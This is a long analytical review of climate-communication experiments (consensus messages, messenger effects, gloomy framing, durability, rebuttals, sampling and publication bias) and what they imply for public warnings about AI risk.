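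In 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative speakers outside a survey by showing online video adverts to conservative voters in two districts for a month. Republicans were a natural audience because only 22% thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress, compared with 83% of Democrats (Scimex, *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*). In one advert, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys talked about military bases at risk from rising seas. In another, Inglis said that climate solutions don't necessarily mean bigger government (BusinessLIVE, *Republicans fighting climate change shape into a faction*, 2021).

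The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the campaign. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, according to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), a respectable result for adverts that people could ignore. But the adverts combined speakers whom conservatives might trust with arguments they might like, so an unknown narrator making the same points might have done just as well. Goldberg and colleagues warn that changing beliefs "does not always lead to changes in behaviors or policy support", in a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource.

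### The gateway belief model, step by step

Consensus messages rely on scientists as a group instead of one surprising speaker. The usual climate version says that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, used an experiment on 1,104 Americans to estimate how such a message might lead to support for action. All their scales ran from 0 to 100, and the model has four steps:

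1. The message raises people's estimate of how many climate scientists agree by 12.8 points.
2. For each extra point of perceived agreement, belief that climate change is happening rises by 0.12 points, and belief that humans cause it rises by 0.15.
3. Worry rises by 0.07 points for each extra point of perceived agreement. It also rises by 0.07 for each point of belief that climate change is happening and by 0.13 for each point of belief that humans cause it.
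4. Support for public action rises by 0.08 points for each point of either belief, and by 0.19 for each point of worry.

We can multiply along the chain to see how much support the message should produce:

worry per point of perceived agreement ≈ 0.07 + (0.12 × 0.07) + (0.15 × 0.13) ≈ 0.098

support per point of perceived agreement ≈ (0.12 × 0.08) + (0.15 × 0.08) + (0.098 × 0.19) ≈ 0.040

support from the message ≈ 12.8 × 0.040 ≈ 0.5

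So even if every link is causal, the message raises support by only about half a point on a 100-point scale.

Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, reanalysed the data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that the message directly affected key beliefs and, as the model predicts, affected support indirectly. Both sides could be right about support, because an effect of half a point would be almost impossible to detect with 1,104 people. An effect that small would also matter very little.

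The same three researchers ran a much larger experiment, described in *The gateway belief model* (2019). They recruited 6,301 Americans, showed half of them the 97% message and gave the rest a word-sorting task. To hide the study's purpose, they placed the climate questions among others about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new *Star Wars* film. This time the message had a significant effect at every step, including support for action.

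Veckalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested a message about this consensus on 10,527 people. In every country, the message changed what people thought scientists believed. It also slightly changed people's own beliefs, but it had no detectable direct effect on support for action.

The American effects look much larger than the international ones, partly because the researchers calculated them differently. Van der Linden and colleagues asked everyone the same questions twice, then divided each effect by the spread of the changes in people's answers. That spread is much narrower than the spread of the answers themselves, because most people answer similarly both times. For example, support for action rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale in the message group and by 0.03 in the control group. The difference of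 0.08 is about 0.09 times the spread of the changes but 0.05 times the spread of the answers.

The table gives the published American effects, the same effects recalculated using the spread of answers, and the international effects.

| Outcome | United States, as published | United States, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
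| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After the recalculation, the two experiments' results are very similar for every outcome except the first. That difference may exist because the Americans had more to learn. They thought about 67% of climate scientists agreed, whereas people in the international sample already put the figure at about 85%. The international sample was also unusually well educated, with 68% holding a university degree.

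People readily accept that scientists agree, but this changes their own beliefs only a little, and their worry and support for action even less. Veckalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found a similar pattern. Consensus messages had an average effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement, but only 0.09 to 0.12 on people's own beliefs and worry. One of the meta-analyses, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

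*The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a preregistered replication in China, reached a more favourable conclusion, suggesting that consensus messages can increase support for climate action there, especially among people less affected by global warming.

Veckalov and colleagues also tested a more alarming version of the message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It was no more effective than the ordinary version at increasing worry, support for action or belief that climate change is a crisis. People may have learned little from the figure, since they had already guessed about 84%. The researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people, because even a little disagreement among scientists can weaken a consensus message.

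Neither experiment found that the message backfired among conservatives. Conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, probably because their initial estimates were lower.

### New reasons for the same policy

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested whether changing the reason given for climate policy affects support for it. In two experiments with about 1,670 Americans, some people read that climate policy would help the economy, bring communities together or improve health. Others read the usual argument that it would reduce the risks of climate change. According to Climate Home News, the alternative arguments did not lead to significantly different levels of support.

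Bernauer and McGrath concluded that policymakers should keep their focus on climate risk. They found that the alternative arguments did no better, which doesn't show that arguments about risk are particularly persuasive or rule out small differences. But the result gives reason to doubt that a new argument for AI regulation will win over people who dislike the old one.

### What gloomy messages do to sharing and action

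The largest comparison of climate messages suggests that the best approach depends on what a campaigner wants people to do. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts proposed the approaches, which included a gloomy message about the consequences of climate change, a statement of the scientific consensus and an exercise in writing a letter for a child to read in the future. The control group read a literary passage.

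The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, which was to search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

Making climate change feel closer in place and time raised belief the most, but by only 2.3 points out of 100. The letter raised support for climate policies the most, by 2.6 points. The gloomy message had by far the largest effect on sharing, raising willingness to share by 12.1%, but it reduced the number of trees people planted. It also reduced policy support among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change.

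None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, and several reduced it. One reason may be that the approaches that reduced planting took longest to complete, which left people with less patience for a boring task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five appeared to increase planting, including the consensus message, but some others still reduced it. The adjustment is uncertain because the researchers didn't randomise how long each person took, and careful readers may both take longer and plant more trees.

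About half of the participants completed all eight pages of the tree-planting task, so no message could have made them do more. This ceiling makes it harder to detect any increase in action, but it doesn't explain why the gloomy message reduced it.

The tournament also shows why it is risky to infer action from attitudes. Within every group, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees, yet the letter increased policy support and reduced planting. The later links in the gateway belief model depend on similar correlations, so a message that raises worry may raise support or action less than the model suggests.

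In a related study, academics were better than the public at forecasting how the approaches would affect Americans' beliefs and policy support, but neither group could accurately forecast the effects on tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports a later tournament in which several strategies motivated action, though telling people their carbon footprint, which major environmental agencies promote, did not.

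### Is AI likely to be easier or harder?

Warnings about AI have more room to change people's minds than climate messages do. Average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100 in the 63-country tournament, while most Americans still don't name AI when asked what could end humanity.

People are also less familiar with the arguments about AI than with those about climate change. Most have had far less time to make up their minds about AI, and fewer have a party position to defend. In Veckalov and colleagues' experiment, the consensus message changed perceptions most among people who hadn't heard it before. In the tournament, many approaches changed beliefs most among people who were uncertain about climate change.

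Most people in the AI Impacts poll didn't change their estimates after reading an argument, so warnings may not persuade people even when their views could still shift. Support for regulating AI is already high, so even a warning that changes many beliefs may add little to it.

The lack of expert agreement is a more serious problem. Climate campaigners can truthfully say that 97% of climate scientists agree about the cause of climate change. In Field's survey of AI experts, only 77% agreed even that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If 88% agreement added nothing to the climate message, 77% may not do much for an AI message either. People who want to challenge an AI consensus message can also quote real experts who disagree. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports that politicising the science undermined a climate consensus message for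 nearly all partisans.

Climate campaigners can also point to damage that people have seen, such as a nearby flood or wildfire. This can make climate change feel closer, which increased belief in it more than any other approach in the tournament. An AI campaigner can't do the same with extinction, but can describe real incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which horrified many people in Engagious's focus groups.

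A surprising speaker may at first have less of an advantage on AI than on climate change. Inglis stood out because he rejected his party's clear position on climate change. A Republican who warns about AI breaks with the party much less clearly, because many Republican voters also want more regulation. If the parties move further apart on AI, politicians who break with their own side could become more persuasive, even as the public becomes harder to persuade overall.

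The climate messenger experiments are least helpful for understanding warnings from AI companies. The closest equivalent would be an oil company executive warning that burning oil could destroy civilisation, and none of the experiments described here tested one. The generals and climate scientists they did test don't produce or sell fossil fuels, so we can't infer from the results for them whether people will hear Altman's warnings as an admission that his product is dangerous or as advertising for it.

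The results on gloomy messages probably transfer better, because they concern how people react to bad news in general. Extinction is a very gloomy subject, so people may share warnings about it widely without doing anything else. The huge audience for Coxon's resignation post would fit this pattern, but view counts don't show what readers did afterwards. The Oxford experiment gives one reason for doubt, since its frightening article raised support for an AI regulator about as much as its hopeful one. However, nobody in that experiment had to do anything that took effort, and the gloomy message in the climate tournament did worst when people had to make an effort.

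It is reasonable to expect a good warning to change beliefs about AI by more than the two or three points typical of climate messages, but there is much less reason to expect a larger effect on policy support or action.

### A Climate Outreach for AI

In 2026 a communications specialist who had worked on climate for more than ten years proposed a new organisation to help people talk to the public about AI safety. It would be modelled on Climate Outreach, a British charity that researches what different groups of people care about and whom they trust, then shares the results for free. Its Britain Talks Climate project began with a survey of 10,385 people and divides the British public into seven groups by their values. Local councils and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, have used its work.

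The AI version would survey the same seven groups about AI, identify which messengers each group trusts and test different messages on them. To save money, it would build on Public Voices in AI, a November 2024 survey of 3,513 British residents. The project would then train doctors, scientists, religious leaders and other trusted people to speak to sceptical adults who aren't looking for information about AI. The proposal's author thinks existing organisations already do most of these jobs separately, but found nobody training such messengers.

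Some readers of the proposal doubted that public opinion is what holds AI safety back. One suggested that officials and professional groups might be a better audience than the general public, and warned against relying too much on the climate comparison. The author replied that governments respond to issues the public cares about, and that public pressure might bring regulation in time to matter. But the author accepts that researchers disagree about how much public opinion influences technology policy. The author expects the organisation to shift opinion by between a few percentage points and a little over ten.

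The upper end of that range looks optimistic. The best approaches in the climate tournament changed beliefs and policy support by less than three points, although repeated contact with a trusted doctor might do more than a few minutes of online material. The climate evidence for matching messengers to audiences is also weaker than the proposal assumes. Benegal and Scruggs's result supports the idea, but Bolsen and colleagues' groups were too small to test it properly, and Goldberg and colleagues didn't separate the speaker's effect from the argument's.

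The case for testing messages is stronger, because even academics couldn't predict which climate approaches would lead to action. But testing messages on seven groups is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two messages in each group, the organisation would need:

7 × 2 × 393 = 5,502 people

To detect a difference of 0.10, the experiment would need a sample of about 22,000. With a smaller sample, it might give campaigners seven sets of advice based mostly on chance.

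The organisation would also find it harder to stay neutral. Climate Outreach can treat the basic science as settled, but experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and an AI organisation would have to decide how seriously to take it. If it talked only about present harms, it might avoid that argument but lose the support of people who want the public to hear about extinction.

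## Samples, effect sizes and how long effects last

The AI studies differ too much to average sensibly, whereas researchers can pool the climate experiments because many of them used similar messages and questions. The table lists the main AI studies, with a standardised effect (*d*) wherever the published numbers allow a rough conversion. It has no column for follow-up because none of the research teams appears to have questioned participants again days or weeks later.

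| Study | Sample | What varied | Control group | Outcome | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500, Prolific, US and Netherlands | Speaker and content together | No | Belief | Estimated chance of extinction up 6.8 points |
| YouGov, second pause poll, 2023 | US adults | Mention of the open letter | Yes | Policy support | Up 3 points (*d* ≈ 0.07) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | About 570, US | Content | Decoy argument only | Belief | Estimated risk up 1.3 points |
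| Oxford articles | 1,200, US | Tone | Yes | Belief, policy support | 9% against 2% rated the risk extremely high |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, Prolific, US and UK | Content | Yes | Belief | Extinction risk up 0.28 on a five-point scale (*d* at least 0.15) |
| *Science Communication* articles (everyday effects) | 3,165, US | Content | Yes | Belief, policy support | View of AI's impact down 0.80 on a seven-point scale |
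| Battiston and colleagues (jobs) | 11,418, Cint, US, Germany and Italy | Content | Yes | Policy support, intention to sign | Demand for intervention up 6.7 points (*d* ≈ 0.17) |
| Brodeur and colleagues (environment) | 2,142, Prolific, US | Speaker and content separately | Yes | Belief, policy support, purchases | Content *d* ≈ 0.36 to 0.52, messenger *d* ≈ 0.02 |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063, five panels, US | Content | No | Choice of message | Jobs first, extinction last |
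| Victim stories | 1,794, Prolific, US, UK and Australia | One victim or statistics | No | Concern | Larger rise after victim stories |
| Social Change Lab, 2026 | 3,467, UK | Content | Unclear | Willingness to act | Environment 100, extinction 14 |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 attendees, US | Nothing | No | Belief | Estimated risk up 6 points |
| Engagious | Focus groups, US | Speaker and content together | No | Dial ratings | No figures |
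| Zhang | 635, China | Speaker and type of risk | No | Credibility, fear, trust | Dataset description only |

### Putting the effects on one scale

Battiston and colleagues reported percentages, which we can convert using odds (the share of people who say yes divided by the share who say no). Their pessimistic speech about jobs raised demand for intervention from 64% to 70.7%, so the odds rose from 1.78 to 2.41:

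d ≈ ln(2.41 ÷ 1.78) × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.17

By the same formula, the optimistic speech lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 0.07.

Hoes and Gilardi don't give standard deviations in their article, but we can work backwards from the p-values. In February 2024 the extinction headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential risks with a p-value below 0.005, so the effect was at least 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the 3,000 participants were in four equal groups of 750:

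d ≥ 2.81 × √(2 ÷ 750) ≈ 0.15

In June, the same method gives at least 0.11 on the five-point scale but about 0.08 on the ten-point scale. The same people rated the same risks on both scales, so some of the differences between AI studies may come from the answer scale alone.

Converting the Oxford result into an effect size can mislead. The odds formula turns 9% and 2% into 0.87, which would be a huge effect for one article. But if the four groups were equal in size, 2% of the control group was about six people, and a few more or fewer would change the figure a lot. The formula also assumes that the article shifted everyone's answers by a similar amount, but it may have strongly affected a small minority.

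We can't convert some results to standardised effect sizes. The Observatory, AI Impacts and Harvard figures are changes in percentage points, and to convert them we would need to know how widely people's answers varied. The MaxDiff survey had no control group, so we can't convert its scores either.

A climate experiment gives a useful benchmark for the studies we can convert. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 climate sceptics to read one of 60 articles on climate change or one of two control articles, and analysed 935 of them. Reading a climate article raised belief in the urgency of climate change by 0.230 standard deviations. An index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation to a charity rose by only 0.072. If the index is a simple average of the four, we can work out the average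 effect on the other three:

(4 × 0.072 − 0.230) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.02

So nearly all of the persuasive effect was on people's beliefs. The AI effects on belief are similar in size to the climate effect on belief, and their effects on action are unlikely to be much larger than 0.02.

Effects on policy support can also be fragile. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, bad news about AI's electricity use raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points out of a possible 200. The p-value was 0.027 in a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence of a rise. The researchers had preregistered that test, so using it was legitimate, but the ordinary two-tailed p-value is 0.053. Without adjustments for traits such as age and trust in scientists, the rise is 4.9 points and the p-value is 0.10.

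### Who takes part

Most of the people in these studies take surveys for money. Brodeur and colleagues paid 75 cents per completed survey, and their control group reported spending an average of about 13 hours a week on Prolific over the previous year. People with that much practice have probably seen many experiments and may be good at guessing what the researchers want to find.

The participants also used AI a lot. On a seven-point scale where 4 means using a chatbot once or twice a week and 7 means several times a day, the control group averaged 4.6, and 18% had a paid subscription. Only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT as of 2025, according to a figure cited in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026). Brodeur and colleagues call their sample representative of the United States, but a sample that matches the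 population on age and sex can still overrepresent AI enthusiasts.

This matters a great deal for polls, because if a panel contains too many people who like AI, the share who agree with an extinction warning will be wrong. Researchers can reduce the problem with quotas, which fix how many people from each group take part, or with weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others'. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology and gender. That helps offset Prolific's tendency to attract liberals, but neither trait strongly predicts how often someone uses a chatbot.

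An experiment depends less on a representative sample than a poll does, because it compares people within the sample. If a warning changes everyone's views by the same amount, even an unusual sample gives the right estimate of its effect. The estimate is wrong when the warning affects some people more than others and the sample contains them in different proportions from the population.

Suppose that a warning moves occasional users of AI by 0.30 standard deviations and regular users by 0.10, and that a third of the public but two thirds of the panel are regular users:

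effect on the public = (2/3 × 0.30) + (1/3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.23

effect on the panel = (1/3 × 0.30) + (2/3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

The experiment would correctly find that the warning works but would underestimate its effect. Weighting by AI use would correct the estimate in this example, if the researchers had asked respondents how much they use AI. It wouldn't help with people who never join panels, perhaps because they distrust both technology companies and pollsters, since the sample would include nobody like them to count more heavily.

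Excluding participants after an experiment starts can also bias the sample. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who couldn't name the environment and AI as the study's two subjects. They then noticed that people in the control group, who hadn't read a text about the environment, were more likely to answer "Artificial Intelligence" and "Employment". Excluding everyone who gave that answer would have removed different kinds of participants from different groups, so the researchers relaxed the rule and kept 111 people they would otherwise have dropped.

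They were right to do so, and they also published the results under the original rule. Most results barely changed under that rule, but the bad news no longer had a significant effect on how people thought AI would affect their own lives or work. Their rule for speed was better designed because it removed the fastest 5% of each group separately, so every group lost the same share. The *Science Communication* and political speech experiments had no such safeguard, and both ended up with noticeably larger control groups.

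The samples also come from few countries. Of Hoes and Gilardi's 10,800 participants, 9,300 were American. Outside the United States and Britain, the only evidence here on extinction warnings comes from the Observatory's small Dutch surveys, since the German, Italian and Chinese studies covered other topics. A warning that an American company may lose control of its AI could sound quite different in a country that has no such company, but nobody has tested this.

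### Do the effects last?

Every AI effect in the table comes from answers people gave within minutes of the message or, at the latest, at the end of an event. Brodeur and colleagues list durability and repeated exposure among topics for future research.

Hoes and Gilardi ran their second experiment 110 days after the first but excluded everyone who had already taken part, which was sensible for a fresh test of the headlines. If they had also sent the February participants a short questionnaire in May, we would know whether five headlines about extinction still made any difference by then.

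Climate research provides the best warning against assuming that effects last. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) randomly varied which articles about climate change people read. The experiment had four waves, with 2,898 Americans taking part in the last. Science coverage immediately made beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, including among Republicans and people who denied that humans cause climate change. Both effects then faded, and the researchers describe the gains in accuracy as "short lived".

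Conversations might affect people more deeply than articles because people can raise their own doubts and get an answer. Remshard and colleagues summarise two studies that tested this by having people talk to ChatGPT about climate change. Czarnek and colleagues found that the conversations reduced specific doubts, and about 36% of the effect remained a month later. Hornsey and colleagues found that the conversations reduced general scepticism, but the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

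The comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. Czarnek's control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, while Hornsey's read a press release about a climate science report. A conversation needs a larger lasting effect to remain more persuasive than a relevant text than to remain more persuasive than an unrelated conversation.

It is also hard to predict the effect in later months from the 36% that remained after one month. If the effect shrank at a steady rate, it halved about every 20 days and would be nearly gone by the summer after a winter campaign. But people might have forgotten most of the conversation within two days and kept the rest for years. Researchers would need several follow-ups to tell which pattern is right.

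Follow-ups are expensive because the remaining effect is so small. Suppose that an AI warning has an immediate effect of 0.20, which an experiment can detect with 393 people per group. If 36% of it remains after a month, the effect is 0.072:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.072² ≈ 3,025

The researchers would need 3,025 people per group at the follow-up. If a quarter of participants dropped out before then, they would have to start with about 4,030 per group.

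One set of climate adverts seems to have done much better. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* measured the effects of three treatments 6, 80, 154 and 229 days after launch. Across those dates, people in one treatment group were 2.25 times as likely as the control group to hold accurate beliefs about the speed of climate change. People in another group were 3.5 times as likely to support investment in green energy. The third treatment had no significant effect, which the paper attributes to a badly worded question.

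These figures appear to be ratios of odds, so a ratio of 2.25 would mean a rise from, say, 40% to 60%. That is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.45, roughly twice the shift in the climate sceptics' beliefs immediately after they read a whole article. Such a large effect from adverts would be remarkable months later. These were quasi-experiments, which lack fully random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also counted days from the launch of the adverts, which some people may have seen much later.

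When AI is constantly in the news, the gap between the treated and control groups can close by the follow-up survey for two reasons. The treated group may forget the warning, in which case the campaign failed to have a lasting effect. The control group may also hear a similar warning elsewhere, in which case the campaign only raised concern sooner. Researchers can tell which happened by checking whether the treated group's concern fell or the control group's rose.

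### When someone answers back

In most of these experiments, nobody disputes the warning. Nyhan and colleagues did test opposition, and found that opinion articles sceptical of climate science weakened the effects of science coverage. The GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, which funded the work, reported in *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* that the positive effects were "all but eliminated". News stories about Republicans and Democrats fighting over climate change didn't have this effect. This suggests that a column calling AI extinction warnings nonsense may weaken them more than a report that the parties disagree.

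*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment on 2,167 people that tested opposing messages about the scientific consensus. Telling people about the consensus raised their estimate of expert agreement by about 20 percentage points. A message that disputed the consensus lowered the estimate by 9 points when people saw it alone. People who saw both messages showed no gain, although adding the two effects would predict a rise of about 11 points.

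We can't predict the result of a public argument by testing each side separately and subtracting one effect from the other. The lack of evidence on rebuttals is therefore a serious gap in the AI research, where the only evidence comes from studies such as the first round of the AI Impacts poll, with 40 people. At Harvard, estimates rose even though the interviewer raised objections, but Soares was there to answer them, and most authors of warnings don't get to reply.

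The climate researchers partly protected the consensus message by warning people in advance that politically motivated groups would try to mislead them. AI campaigners probably could not fairly do the same. The rival climate message was misinformation, but many people who dispute the risk of extinction from AI are experts giving their honest opinion, and a campaign that told the public to distrust them would itself be misleading.

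### Paid reading and real behaviour

Participants in an online experiment read the warning because they have to. Outside the experiment, most would scroll past it. If a post has an effect of 0.20 on people who read it, and 5% of those who see it read it, its average effect on everyone who sees it is 0.01. Remshard and colleagues make the same point about educational material in general: something that people won't use outside a paid study will achieve far less than the study suggests. An article that persuades slightly less well but gets twice as many readers would be the better choice, and the AI experiments can't identify it.

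What people say they like is also a poor guide to how they will respond. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) ran a field trial with Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. In the week before a local talk, they randomly assigned each user to an advert with either a polite invitation or an urgent instruction to come. The adverts also showed either protests, effects of climate change such as flooding, or a diverse group of people.

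In *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (London School of Economics, 2026), researchers first asked focus groups about the wording. The groups preferred the polite version, but the urgent one got a better response on Facebook. The urgent version did best with pictures of climate damage, while pictures meant to signal that everyone was welcome did worse.

The trial has large numbers and a real setting, but a click is a small act. Glessmer (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the people who clicked went to the talk, and that some may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm their prejudices. With so many users, a tiny difference can also be statistically significant. If half of the 350,000 saw each wording and about 1% clicked, the margin of error for the difference would be:

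1.96 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 175,000) ≈ 0.0007

That advantage is 0.07 percentage points, or about 115 clicks in each half of the sample, and might fill a few seats or none.

The trial compared the adverts only with each other, so it doesn't show that "asking nicely backfires", which is how Shreedhar summed up the results. The urgent advert's advantage was largest in Birmingham and smallest in Cardiff, which is a reason not to assume, without testing, that it would hold in another country and on another subject.

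But the mismatch with the focus groups is a concern for anyone using similar methods to test AI messages. Engagious chose its script by watching focus groups turn dials, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to pick the most compelling sentence. Neither method shows what the same people would do if they saw the message in a social media feed. Social Change Lab's petition is a better test of behaviour, although its participants were still paid to read.

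*The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* found a similar gap between opinion and action. In this experiment, accurate information about what scientists think changed people's beliefs in the short run, but didn't increase their support for policy action or their willingness to donate real money to climate causes.

### Who runs the studies and what they publish

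Many of the people who test AI warnings also want the warnings to work. The Existential Risk Observatory exists to spread awareness, and Soares helped to study the effect of his own talk. Their numbers could still be right, and advocates have a good reason to want accurate results, since a campaign built on a bad message wastes their money. But their study designs are worth checking. The Observatory, for example, counted only rises, which made an unfavourable result very unlikely.

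Some researchers have a commercial interest in finding that wording matters. One member of the Trippenbach team works at Blue State, which runs campaigns for clients, and Engagious tests messages for a living. Clients would have less reason to hire either company if every reasonable message worked about equally well. Engagious says the most important result of its dial tests is that there is a "compelling narrative" that works with men and women of both ideologies. That may be true, but without dial scores readers can't see how much better this narrative did than another.

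The larger danger is in the studies we never see. A campaign group that compares two slogans and finds no difference has little reason to write it up. Suppose that 20 groups each test a new slogan that is exactly as persuasive as the old one, and publish only if the new one wins significantly. Each has a 2.5% chance of a false win, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

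Readers would then see the one success but not the 19 failures. AI companies may also test how the public responds to their warnings, and they have even less reason to share the results with critics or competitors.

Null results are sometimes published. Brodeur and colleagues reported that the messenger made almost no difference, and Hoes and Gilardi's paper was newsworthy because it found no consistent distraction. Both papers also had something else to report. A study that found only that a scientist's warning about extinction had no effect might be harder to publish. Preregistration helps because it leaves a public record of planned studies, so reviewers can ask what happened to them.

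Published studies can also leave out results. Brodeur and colleagues list the messenger's perceived credibility and people's willingness to share the information among their secondary outcomes, but report results for neither. Hoes and Gilardi's article likewise gives no results for their petition. The signing data would be some of the best evidence available on whether extinction warnings lead people to act, and since the researchers have put their data and code online, someone else could do the analysis.
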